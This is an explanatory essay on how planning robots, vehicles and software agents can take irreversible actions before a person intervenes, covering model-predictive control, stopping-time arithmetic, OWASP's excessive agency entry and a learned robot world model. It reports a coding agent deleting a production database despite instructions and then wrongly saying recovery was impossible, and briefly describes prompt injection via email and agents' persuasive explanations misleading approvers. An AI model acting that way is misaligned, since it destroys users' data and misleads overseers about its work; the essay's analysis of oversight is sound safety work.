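# Excessive autonomy in planning robots and vehicles that act before a person can intervene

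## Planning, commitment and the time a person needs to intervene

Excessive autonomy is a design fault in which a machine takes high-impact actions without an independent check or approval. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, treats it as one part of a wider fault called excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, so that its errors do damage. Robots and vehicles raise the same concern because many of them plan. They predict where different sequences of actions would lead, choose one and start carrying it out. If the sequence includes an action that nobody can undo, a person watching may notice the mistake too late to stop it. Whether that happens depends largely on how long the machine stays committed to its choice and how long the person takes to notice, decide and act.

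### How a planning agent works

In robotics, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. At each moment, the agent and its surroundings are in some state. For a car, the state includes the position, speed and heading of the car and of every other road user nearby. The agent takes an action, such as pressing the brake to a certain depth, the state changes, the sensors deliver new readings, and the loop repeats. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) describes this loop formally, with an agent that observes only part of the state and has to maintain a belief about the rest. For example, a pedestrian behind a parked van is part of the state even if no camera has detected her.

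A planning agent also has a predictive model, a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Engineers can write this function from the laws of physics, or a program can learn it from data, in which case it is called a world model. The agent feeds each predicted state back into the model with the next action, producing a sequence of predicted states called a rollout. A cost function then assigns each rollout a number, which is high for a collision and lower for slow progress or a jerky ride. The agent compares candidate action sequences and chooses the lowest-cost one it can find.

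Model-predictive control does all this again and again while the machine is moving. The method took hold in chemical engineering in the 1970s, according to Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, partly because chemical processes change slowly enough that even the computers of the time could finish an optimisation between one adjustment and the next. Robots now solve such problems tens or hundreds of times a second. At time $t$ the problem is

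$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g(x_k,u_k) + h(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = x(t),\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k\in\mathcal{X},\quad u_k\in\mathcal{U},\quad x_N\in\mathcal{X}_f .$$

The planner chooses the $N$ actions $u_0$ to $u_{N-1}$ that minimize the total cost, which is the sum of the cost $g$ of each step and a cost $h$ for the state in which the plan ends. The second line gives the conditions. The prediction must start from the state just measured, $x(t)$, and each later state must follow from the previous one according to the model $f$. Every state must lie in the permitted set $\mathcal{X}$ (on the road, for example), every action must be one the machine can perform, and the last state must fall in a set $\mathcal{X}_f$ that the designer has chosen as a good place for a plan to end. Gammelli and colleagues use a linear model. *Generalized Model Predictive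 Path Integral Control as Expectation--Maximization* (2026) uses the same structure but lets $f$ be an arbitrary function, as a learned model usually requires.

Standard model-predictive control solves for a list of actions but carries out only the first. It discards the others, measures the state again and re-solves the problem. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, discarding the old actions lets each new measurement affect the next one.

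### A long plan is not a long commitment

The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent predicts when it chooses a plan. The execution horizon is how much of the plan it carries out before revising it. A long planning horizon does not by itself commit the agent to following the plan for long. For example, if a plan has 50 steps of a tenth of a second each and the agent revises it after every step, the agent predicts five seconds ahead but commits to only a tenth of a second of action.

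A short planning horizon can be more dangerous than a long one. Gammelli and colleagues describe a car that drives fast towards an obstacle and brakes too late because its controller looks only a little way ahead. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a one-second horizon predicts only the next 20 m of road, but it needs 33.3 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². By the time an obstacle enters its predictions, no plan can satisfy all the conditions in the formula, although every earlier plan did. Control engineers call the missing property persistent feasibility. A longer horizon helps to restore it, and so does a well-chosen end set $\mathcal{X}_f$, for instance one that admits only states from which the car can still stop. However, when the model is learned, its errors can build up over a longer rollout.

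Designers also choose the execution horizon, which is usually one step. In a worked example in *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2026), the controller applies its first plan for two seconds before solving the problem again, and a separate control horizon can regulate how long each plan runs. *Model predictive quantum control* (2025), on steering quantum systems, keeps the first M steps of each plan instead of only the first. Some robot arms similarly carry out a block of actions, called an action chunk, from one computation. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 40 m if it follows a plan for two seconds without revising it. A person may still be able to intervene during those two seconds, but only if the designers gave the stop command priority over the running plan.

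Computation delay commits a vehicle to some motion even when its execution horizon is short, because it keeps driving on the previous plan while it computes the next one. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) accounts for this delay by treating the motion within the next planning step as fixed. The planner accepts a plan only if, after completing that motion, the vehicle could still brake to a full stop before reaching the nearest object. Checking only whether the vehicle could brake now would not be enough, because a newly computed decision to brake cannot take effect immediately.

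Old information has the same effect as slow computing. According to Gammelli and colleagues, a typical drone's trajectory planner runs about ten times a second, but its three-dimensional map may update only twice a second. A plan a tenth of a second old can therefore rely on a map half a second old, and a machine moving at 20 m/s travels 10 m in half a second. Any radio link to a distant supervisor adds delay twice, once when the machine sends the picture and again when the supervisor sends back a command. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case that combines several of these problems: a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from its sensors, its model predicts a clear path, its planner selects that path, and the execution delay leaves too little time to stop.

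Software also cannot remove a vehicle's momentum. Even if the controller revises its plan a thousand times a second, the vehicle still needs tens of metres to stop.

### The point of no return

An action is irreversible if no later action can undo its harmful effect. It can be conspicuous, like a robot arm letting go of a glass, or very ordinary, like a car keeping the same speed for a moment too long as it closes on an obstacle. The point of no return is the moment after which no available action can avoid the harm. It comes before the harm itself, sometimes well before.

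Robotics has a precise version of this idea for crashes. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, define an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot will eventually collide, whatever trajectory it takes. The definition accounts for how the robot can move and how the obstacles move. A planner should therefore never enter such a state, even when nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

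LaValle treats the same set of states in *The region of inevitable collision*, part of his textbook on planning algorithms. His opening example is a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a wall, which it has not yet hit but can no longer avoid. At very low speeds the inevitable collision states are nearly the same as the collision states, but the set grows quickly with speed. For a point of unit mass with a braking force of at most one, the shortest stopping distance from speed $v$ is $v^2/2$, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

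Some of the driving literature uses "point of no return" more loosely. In *A Risk and Comfort Optimizing Motion Planning Scheme for Merging Scenarios* (2019), a vehicle that passes this point has lost its last fail-safe trajectory. It can only react until it reaches a "point of guaranteed arrival", but it may still complete the merge unharmed. A point of no return in this sense therefore comes before a crash is inevitable.

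Engineers also measure how much time remains to prevent a collision. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines the time to manoeuvre as the latest moment at which starting a given manoeuvre still prevents the collision. For braking, this is called the time to brake, and for steering, the time to steer. The time to react is the largest value over all the manoeuvres considered, because a driver who can no longer stop may still be able to swerve. *The Safety Shell* (2023) builds a similar quantity, the "last safe intervention time", into the architecture of an automated vehicle. This time falls to zero when no emergency response removes all the unreasonable risk.

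None of these figures is easy to obtain in a cluttered scene. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision, and *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* finds most approximations either too conservative or unable to guarantee safety. This makes human oversight harder, because the machine estimates the time left from its predictions, and a person is most needed when those predictions are wrong. A vehicle that has misjudged an obstacle as harmless may show ample time to intervene until it hits the obstacle.

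### The time a person needs

The intervention time runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the physical effect of the person's command. Road engineers have studied most of this interval as perception-reaction time. In the National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), perception-reaction time starts when the hazard comes into the driver's view and ends when the manoeuvre begins, for example when the foot first touches the brake pedal. In that time the driver has to see the hazard, recognise it, decide what to do and move a foot. The intervention time is slightly longer because the brakes still have to act.

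A person can avert the harm only if the intervention time is shorter than the time left to the point of no return, with both clocks starting at the first visible sign. The condition is necessary and far from sufficient (the person also has to give the right command). For a vehicle that can only brake, in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle, it becomes

$$t_{\text{int}} < \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a},$$

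where $t_{\text{int}}$ is the intervention time, $d$ the distance to the obstacle when it first becomes visible, $v$ the speed and $a$ the braking deceleration. The first term on the right is the time to impact at constant speed. The second takes off the stretch that braking needs.

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that deliver 6 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m to stop. If an obstacle is 60 m ahead, the vehicle can travel another 26.7 m, which takes 1.33 s, before it has to brake. A person who needs 2.5 s to intervene is more than a second late. By the time the brakes act, the vehicle has covered 50 m, and full braking over the remaining 10 m slows it only to about 16.7 m/s, or 60 km/h. Braking late is still worthwhile because it removes about 30 per cent of the impact energy, but it does not prevent the crash.

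Replanning does not solve this problem. At ten plans a second, the vehicle produces 25 plans while the person is reacting. If the software has misclassified the obstacle and no new measurement corrects the mistake, every one of those plans repeats it. If a new measurement corrects it in the first second or so, the vehicle can brake without the person's help.

Steering instead would still not leave enough time for a person who needs 2.5 s to respond. Even if the tyres could accelerate the vehicle sideways at 6 m/s² from the first instant, and a shift of two metres cleared the obstacle, the shift would take about 0.8 s. The swerve would therefore have to begin within 2.2 s of the first sign.

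The result depends on the assumed reaction time of 2.5 s. American road designers use this value, but the National Academies warn against treating it as a fixed human trait. For unexpected obstacles, they list 1.6 s in good visibility and 5 s or more in poor visibility. The US Federal Highway Administration, in *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, says that 2.5 s exceeds the reaction time of the 90th-percentile driver and that normal values range from about 0.75 to 1.5 s. It estimates that an average driver, with a reaction time of 1.1 s, needs 200 feet (61 m) to stop from 45 mph (about 20 m/s). That driver would stop roughly at the obstacle, and one who takes 1.6 s would hit it. The braking figure is less doubtful, since the agency also says that most vehicles can brake at 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²) or more in an emergency. All these reaction times are for people who are already driving. Someone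 who is only supervising an automated vehicle, with hands and feet at rest, may well take longer.

Speed changes the answer more than anything else in the formula. With the obstacle still 60 m away and the same brakes:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time left to the point of no return | If braking starts after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33.3 m | 1.33 s | hits the obstacle at 16.7 m/s |
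| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 18.8 m | 2.75 s | stops 3.8 m short |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 8.3 m | 5.17 s | stops 26.7 m short |

Halving the speed from 20 to 10 m/s almost quadruples the time available, because the vehicle travels half as fast and needs only a quarter of the distance to stop. A person who takes 2.5 s to react now has 2.67 s to spare. With these brakes and this obstacle, that reaction is too slow at speeds above about 15.7 m/s, or 57 km/h.

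## The OWASP entry on excessive agency, applied to robots and vehicles

OWASP wrote its entry on excessive agency for software built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. An LLM by itself only produces text. It gains some agency when a developer connects it to tools, such as a function that reads a mailbox or edits a database, and lets its output determine which tools run. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when an LLM's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused the malfunction. The model may have invented a fact or misread a badly written prompt, or an attacker may have hidden instructions in an email that the model reads, an attack known as prompt injection.

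The definition does not specify what causes the malfunction, so it applies fairly easily to a machine whose camera or predictive model has failed, though the remedies are harder to apply.

### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP traces excessive agency to one or more of three root causes. Excessive functionality means the agent has tools its task does not need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents may pick a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them. An extension that the developers tried and abandoned may remain available to the agent. A tool meant to run one shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) may also be able to run others.

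A tool has excessive permissions when it can do more in other systems than its task requires. For example, a tool that only needs to read data may log in to the database with an account that can also insert, change and delete records. A tool that serves one user may log in with a privileged account that can access every user's files.

OWASP defines excessive autonomy as the failure to "independently verify and approve high-impact actions". Its example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking them to confirm.

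OWASP illustrates excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy with an assistant that summarises incoming email. Its extension can also send messages, and an attacker's email makes the LLM search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could prevent this with an extension that only reads mail, a login that only permits reading, or a rule that the user reviews every draft and presses "send".

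Most of the recommended mitigations limit the available tools or their permissions, but two put a check between a decision and its effect. User approval means a person must approve high-impact actions first, so an application that writes social media posts would ask its user before publishing one. Complete mediation means the receiving system checks every request against a security policy instead of relying on the LLM to decide what is allowed. An attacker who has fooled the LLM must still get past a check that the LLM does not control.

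OWASP also recommends logging and rate limits, but only to reduce the damage. Limiting how many emails an agent can send per minute does not stop the first bad one, but it gives someone a better chance of noticing before the agent has sent a thousand.

### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency was eighth on the 2023 list. *LLM08*, a copy of that year's entry, has the same three root causes as the 2025 version and almost the same examples. However, it says a person should approve "all actions" before the agent takes them, while in the 2025 version, only high-impact actions need approval. This is far more practical, but someone has to work out in advance which actions are high-impact.

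The entry rose to sixth on the 2025 list and to third on the current one, published on 3 August (OWASP, 2026), behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Earlier rankings had relied entirely on the judgement of practitioners. ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed the project's co-chair Steve Wilson, reports that for the new ranking the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86 per cent) had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort.

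The practitioners' vote still counts for three quarters of each ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders explained that one noisy year of data should not outweigh the collective judgement of practitioners. The data can still move an entry by a tier when it differs widely from the vote.

The data's support for third place is less clear. In an announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports close agreement for a different entry, sensitive information disclosure. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a summary by a company that sells tests for AI agents, also says that OWASP has the most confidence in that entry,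 although it attributes excessive agency's rise to agreement between votes and incidents too. Both entries may well have scored highly on both expert judgement and recorded incidents. The ranking measures concern and recorded incidents in LLM applications, so it is weak evidence about planning robots.

The 2026 text keeps the definition and the three root causes, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The recommended checks have become more specific. According to Respan, OWASP now recommends keeping credentials and the ability to change anything in trusted code outside the model. A policy engine with fixed rules should then recheck the purpose and details of each privileged request at the moment of execution, and this timing matters a great deal for robots.

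OWASP (2025) also released a separate list in December, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for agents that use tools, keep memories between sessions and trigger consequences in other systems. It adds a principle of least agency, under which developers should avoid giving an agent autonomy that its task does not require. This extends the older security principle of least privilege, which limits a program to the access it needs, by also covering whether the program should decide and act by itself at all.

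In the agentic list, human approval is a possible point of attack. The entry Human-Agent Trust Exploitation covers cases where an agent's confident, polished explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions. An approval step therefore protects a system only if the person can judge the request without relying on the agent's account of it.

Some practitioners doubt that more approval steps will help, and their arguments also apply to robots, though not equally strongly. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an agent generates its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, prefers strict permissions because a developer can make them deterministic even though the model is not.

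### What happens to approval in software

A case from July 2025 shows the fault in software, its original setting. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted his production database (the live data, not a test copy) although he had repeatedly told it to make no changes without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin learned of the deletion only afterward.

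His instruction to change nothing was part of the conversation with the model. The database did not enforce it, so the agent could still delete the data. Complete mediation addresses this situation. If the database had refused destructive commands from the agent's account, the agent's failure to follow the instruction would have done no damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

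The agent also wrote that restoring the data was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it, so the deletion was reversible even though it happened too fast for him to stop. Software often allows this kind of recovery because someone can keep a second copy of the data, but when a vehicle kills a pedestrian, the harm is permanent.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of tool calls that other companies' agents made through the programming interface for its Claude models. A tool call is a request to use a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. About 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent seemed to involve a person in some way.

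In the data on Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user.) Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong.

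Approval fatigue could explain part of this. A person who confirms hundreds of harmless requests has less and less reason to read the next one carefully. But growing trust or skill could produce the same figures, and the rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users have not simply stopped paying attention.

These measurements cannot show whether supervision works. Claude itself classified the tool calls, and it could not see every safeguard that customers had built around their agents. An interruption rate does not measure how many interruptions came in time, or how many harmful actions nobody interrupted. A low share of irreversible actions is also a poor guide to total harm, because an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day at the average rate takes eight irreversible actions a day, any of which could be trivial or disastrous. The data also come from one company's software products.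 Watching and interrupting may work well for a coding agent whose work someone can usually undo, but poorly for a vehicle that passes the point of no return in just over a second.

### Parmar's sentence on planning agents

OWASP's examples are all digital, involving documents, databases, mailboxes, shell commands and social media posts. The 2025 entry describes the possible impacts in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three standard properties of secure information. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 text mentions a robot, a vehicle or a physical injury, and OWASP does not appear to have published a version of the entry for physical machines.

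Parmar (2026) extends OWASP's entry on excessive agency to planning machines in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, a survey published in April. In a short list that maps OWASP's risks onto world models, he writes that model-predictive agents with long-horizon plans can take irreversible actions in the real world before a person can intervene. He calls this risk "excessive autonomy", which is OWASP's name for one of the three root causes of excessive agency. He does not discuss the other two, excessive functionality and excessive permissions, in that list.

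Parmar makes the claim in one sentence, without citing a source or an incident. His experiment measures how a corrupted input disturbs a world model's internal predictions, and it involves no human supervisor. He also describes four hypothetical scenarios. In one, the manipulated input is a sticker on a road sign, which leads a car's world model to predict an empty lane, and the car moves into oncoming traffic. Parmar does not estimate how long an occupant would have had to react or what a check could have prevented. He acknowledges that the work is a survey and analysis and does not evaluate deployed systems.

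Parmar uses OWASP's list because many systems with world models also contain an LLM to interpret observations or make high-level plans. This justifies the mapping for those systems, but not for a model-predictive controller without an LLM, which can also commit a vehicle to a collision. Parmar notes that OWASP's list does not explicitly address the model-based planning loop.

Other surveys support the general concern but do not test Parmar's claim. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) observes that an unsafe plan or a compromised controller can cause physical harm where the same fault in ordinary software would cause a digital error. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites Parmar's mapping in a single clause. Wang and colleagues draw on work about the tool permissions of software agents, but for a world model they also require a trace from the prediction to its consequence. For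 Parmar's claim, such a trace would have to show which prediction was wrong, which action it led to, when that action became irreversible and when a person could have stepped in.

The wording also needs one correction, because the machine's execution horizon and momentum, not the length of its plan, commit it to an action.

Parmar's proposed remedy, which he calls friction for irreversible actions, requires a person to explicitly confirm any irreversible, high-consequence action that a planner with a world model generates. His checklist for builders sets the target at 100 per cent compliance, but a supervisor could meet it by pressing "yes" each time without looking. This is a concern because world models present their predictions as rich, coherent scenes, which Parmar expects people to trust more than a simple classification, even when the predictions are wrong.

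### The three causes in a warehouse robot and a car

Neither OWASP nor Parmar works out what the three root causes would mean for a moving machine. One reasonable translation is the following:

| Root cause | In OWASP's software | In a warehouse robot | In a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | tools the agent can call | permitted movements, such as driving, turning and lifting | permitted manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or reversing |
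| Permissions | what those tools can read or change | limits on speed, force and area | limits on speed, braking, steering and area |
| Autonomy | high-impact actions without independent approval | time or distance covered without an independent check | time or distance covered without an independent check |

A robot that carries boxes between shelves and a packing station needs to drive along marked lanes, turn, stop and lift. If its planner can also send arbitrary torques to the wheels, it can make almost any movement, which is the equivalent of having an open-ended shell command. A narrower command, such as "drive to the next marker in this lane", is closer to the single-purpose tools that OWASP recommends. A fast test mode that engineers used during installation and forgot to remove would correspond to the abandoned extension.

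Removing functions from a vehicle can create new dangers, which rarely happens when an email assistant loses the ability to send messages. A shuttle on a fixed route may have no need to overtake, and banning that manoeuvre removes a source of head-on collisions. But if the ban also prevents the shuttle from ever crossing a lane marking, it can no longer swerve around an obstacle when it is too late to brake. Removing manoeuvres may therefore make a collision unavoidable sooner, so designers have to distinguish manoeuvres that the task does not need from those that an emergency might require.

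Permissions apply more directly, and limiting them does more good in a physical machine than in software. Suppose the warehouse robot can brake at 2 m/s² and a fallen box becomes visible 4 m ahead. If the robot is permitted to travel at 2 m/s, it has 1.5 s left before it must brake. A supervisor who needs 2.5 s to intervene cannot stop it before it hits the box. At 1 m/s, the robot has 3.75 s before it must brake, so the same supervisor can stop it 1.25 m short of the box. If the supervisor fails to act, the collision has only a quarter of the energy it would have at 2 m/s.

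OWASP treats rate limits only as a way to contain damage, but a speed limit on a robot or vehicle can also prevent it, because a slower machine gives a person more time to intervene and can be stopped closer to a collision. Rules for industrial robots already tie speed to the distance from people. Limits on area can also prevent harm, since a robot that can enter only the aisles it needs for the current job cannot hit anyone in the others. This is like restricting a software tool to the current user's files.

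Where engineers enforce these limits matters as much as the values they choose. A planner that only adds a penalty for going too fast may still exceed the limit when another penalty outweighs it. A motor controller that rejects any command above 1 m/s enforces the limit regardless of what the planner predicts. Hayes's point about software permissions applies here almost unchanged.

Autonomy requires more care because frequent replanning can be mistaken for review. A planner may revise its plan ten times a second, but each revision uses the same sensors and predictive model, so it does not count as independent verification in OWASP's sense. The important interval is the time between checks by something that could catch the planner's errors, such as a separate obstacle sensor or a person. A car at 20 m/s travels 2 m between checks if a separate system examines its commands ten times a second,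 but 200 m if its only independent check is a person who looks up every ten seconds.

### Where approval fails and where it still works

A person cannot approve each action of a machine that makes ten decisions a second. The machine makes 36,000 decisions in an hour of driving, and a person who spent 2.5 seconds on each would need 25 hours to review them.

Even when people need to review only doubtful cases, a fast system can leave many of them unreviewed. Parmar suggests that planners should halt or flag any rollout whose uncertainty exceeds a set limit, and a system passes his checklist if fewer than 1 per cent of its rollouts exceed that limit without human review. If a planner produces one rollout per decision at ten decisions a second, nearly 360 doubtful rollouts an hour could go unreviewed and the system would still pass. The criterion would allow far more for planners that compare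 many candidate plans for each decision. Parmar describes his criteria as indicative starting points, and this one probably suits slower systems better.

Refusal is a problem for a moving vehicle even when there are few requests. If a user refuses an agent's request to delete a document, or never answers it, the document stays as it was. But if a supervisor rejects the next plan of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car keeps moving and has to do something while it waits for another decision.

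The designers therefore have to choose what the car does when approval does not arrive. Braking, the obvious choice, could leave it stopped on a level crossing or in the path of a fire engine. Waiting for people causes problems even at low speed. Waymo's driverless cars held up traffic in San Francisco during a blackout in 2025 while they waited for human confirmation. Unlike software that can simply block a refused action, a car on the road has to take another action instead, and that action needs its own safety check.

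Maccherone's objection is also stronger for a machine that keeps replanning. When a supervisor approves a robot's plan, the controller usually has not yet computed the movements the robot will make three seconds later, because they depend on measurements it has not taken. The supervisor can therefore approve a destination, a manoeuvre or a set of limits, but not the exact sequence of actions. Maccherone's preferred alternative, rapid feedback, can protect people only if it arrives while a crash can still be avoided, although later feedback may help the system learn.

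Approval remains useful when the machine can wait safely for longer than the person needs to decide. The warehouse robot can stop at the entrance to an aisle and request permission to enter. A robot arm with a secure grip can hold a heavy part above a bench until a person approves its release. A parked car can wait for approval before joining the road. The situation stays much the same while the request is pending, as it does in a database, so a supervisor can take thirty seconds to decide without adding to the danger.

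Even then, the approval can go out of date. Someone may walk into the aisle after the supervisor approves the task but before the robot moves. This is why the 2026 recommendation to recheck requests at the moment of execution matters for robots. The person approves the task, and an independent system keeps checking that its conditions still hold while the robot carries it out. That check has to be automatic to keep up with the robot.

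A further difficulty with Parmar's proposal is that the system must recognise an irreversible action before it can ask anyone to confirm it. In software, dangerous operations are often named functions such as "delete" or "send", so a developer can attach a confirmation step to them. A car has no separate function for holding its speed a moment too long, and whether doing so is irreversible depends on the positions and movements of everything nearby.

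The planner could use its world model to identify when to ask for confirmation, but Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. If the model wrongly predicts an empty lane, the planner detects no risk of collision and doesn't ask for confirmation. The supervisor then receives no request when one is most needed, unless a sensor or program that doesn't rely on the same prediction raises the alarm.

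## A robot that plans with a learned world model

A confirmation step works only if the robot's predictions are good enough to trigger it, so it matters how a planner makes and uses its predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for robot arms, is a useful example because Meta published the procedure in detail. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, an encoder, which is a network that turns an image into a grid of numbers called features, learned from more than a million hours of video. In the second, another network, the predictor, learned how those features change when a robot arm moves, using less than 62 hours of video of an arm that people operated by remote control.

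### One decision, from camera image to movement

The arm works at a table in view of a single camera, and a person sets the task with a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place. The encoder turns the current camera image and the photograph each into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell. The planner then draws 800 candidate actions at random. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

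For each candidate, the predictor computes the features that the camera image would have afterwards. The planner scores the result with

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1 ,$$

where $z$ stands for the current features, $s$ for the position of the hand and gripper, $P$ for the prediction after $T$ actions and $z_g$ for the features of the photograph. The score adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and the desired features, so a low score means that the predicted scene resembles the photograph. The formula has no separate penalty for a collision or a dropped object. Such an event raises the score only if it makes the predicted scene look less like the goal. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a model's internal state can be sufficient for a task and still omit something that safety depends on.

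The planner keeps the best candidates, calculates their mean and spread, and draws the next 800 from that narrower range. If the best ones all move the hand about 5 cm to the left, most of the next ones will too. After ten rounds, the robot makes the movement at the mean of the final range, then takes a new picture and starts the search again. Engineers call this search the cross-entropy method. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses it with 300 candidates per round and bases each new round on the best ten.

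In the timed robot tests, $T$ was 1, so the planning horizon and the execution horizon were both a single action. Computing that action took 16 seconds on one graphics card. With a model that generates video instead of features, a search with only a tenth as many candidates per round took four minutes. Assran and colleagues also limited each action to about 13 cm of hand movement, because the model had seen few larger ones. (The limit as they write it, a total of 7.5 cm over the three directions, would be stricter. The 13 cm figure fits a limit of 7.5 cm in each direction.)

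The arm reached a target position in every trial. Handling objects was harder, although V-JEPA 2-AC did better than Octo, a policy that outputs actions directly without planning:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, cup | V-JEPA 2-AC, box | Octo, cup | Octo, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 65% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Move while holding the object | 75% | 75% | 15% | 70% |
| Pick up and place | 80% | 65% | 15% | 10% |

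Each figure covers 20 attempts, ten in each of two laboratories, so a gap of ten percentage points is a difference of only two attempts. The researchers tried several camera positions before settling on one that worked well.

The robot's arm stands still for 16 seconds before each action, but the planner settles on the action only at the end of that wait, so a supervisor can't use most of the time to review it. In the training videos, one action covers a quarter of a second. If the real arm moves as fast, nobody could stop it partway through an action. A confirmation step of a few seconds would add little to the 16-second wait. The predicted scene consists of about 360,000 feature values rather than a picture, so the supervisor would have to judge the planned movement instead, which a screen could show as an arrow.

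For picking and placing, a person also does the long-range planning by giving the robot two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The robot works towards the first for four actions, the second for ten and the final goal for four. These 18 actions take almost five minutes of computing. The program switches goals after a fixed number of actions, so it would move to the next stage even if the grasp had failed.

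Some newer planners are much faster but carry out more actions before planning again. *WA-JEPA* (2026) reports 32 milliseconds per decision on a pushing task, compared with 1,047 for an earlier planner, but its planner carries out 25 actions before planning again, so it plans at most twice in a 50-action attempt. The planner in *Two Actions from One State* (2026) looks 25 steps ahead and carries out five. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a family of robot world models, also plans several actions ahead but searches again at every time step. A person supervising the 32-millisecond planner loses the long pause before each movement and has to wait through more movements before the robot looks again.

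### How errors accumulate

A rollout feeds each prediction back into the model, so each error becomes part of the next input. Assran and colleagues report that accuracy falls as the rollout gets longer. They trained the predictor partly on two-step rollouts to reduce the problem.

Suppose a robot has to push a cup towards the edge of a table and leave it 8 cm short. The cup starts 58 cm from the edge. The model predicts that each push moves it 5 cm, so the planner chooses ten pushes. In reality each push moves the cup 6 cm. The 1 cm errors add up, and if the robot carries out the whole plan without checking the cup's position, the cup travels 60 cm and falls off.

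Errors can also grow or shrink by themselves as the rollout continues. If $e_k$ is the error after $k$ steps, $\varepsilon$ the new error at each step and $L$ the factor by which a step multiplies the error already there, then

$$e_{k+1} = L\,e_k + \varepsilon .$$

With a new error of 1 cm at each step, the result depends heavily on $L$:

| Factor $L$ | Error after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
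|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (old errors fade) | 1 cm | 3.4 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 1 (old errors persist) | 1 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.2 (old errors grow) | 1 cm | 7.4 cm | 26 cm |

The cup corresponds to the middle row. A ball balanced on a tray would behave more like the bottom row, because a small error in its position soon becomes a large one. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on how far the chosen plan can fall short of the best one. This bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, though a particular planner may do much better.

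### Why a planner selects overrated plans

Because a planner takes the plan with the best predicted outcome, it favours plans that the model overrates.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 ways of moving a hand past a shelf. The model predicts 990 of them correctly. The other ten would hit the shelf, but each has a 10 per cent chance of being predicted as a clear shortcut, which would give it the best score. On average, the model mispredicts one plan in 1,000. A planner that chose at random would pick a mispredicted plan once in 1,000 decisions on average. A planner that picks the plan with the best predicted score chooses a mispredicted one whenever the model is wrong about at least one of the ten. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent.

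More computing power can increase the risk. If the planner compares 2,000 plans and 20 of them are of the dangerous kind, the probability rises to 88 per cent. The cross-entropy method adds to the risk because it samples later plans near the highest-scoring early ones, including any that scored well by mistake.

Planners run into such errors partly because they query the model with actions unlike those in its training data. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares the effect to adversarial examples, inputs that fool an image classifier. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) attributes the problem to the mismatch in actions and has the planner search over learned skills, which resemble the training data more closely than random movements do. The same planner then reaches more distant goals. The 13 cm limit on V-JEPA 2-AC's movements is a simpler precaution of the same kind.

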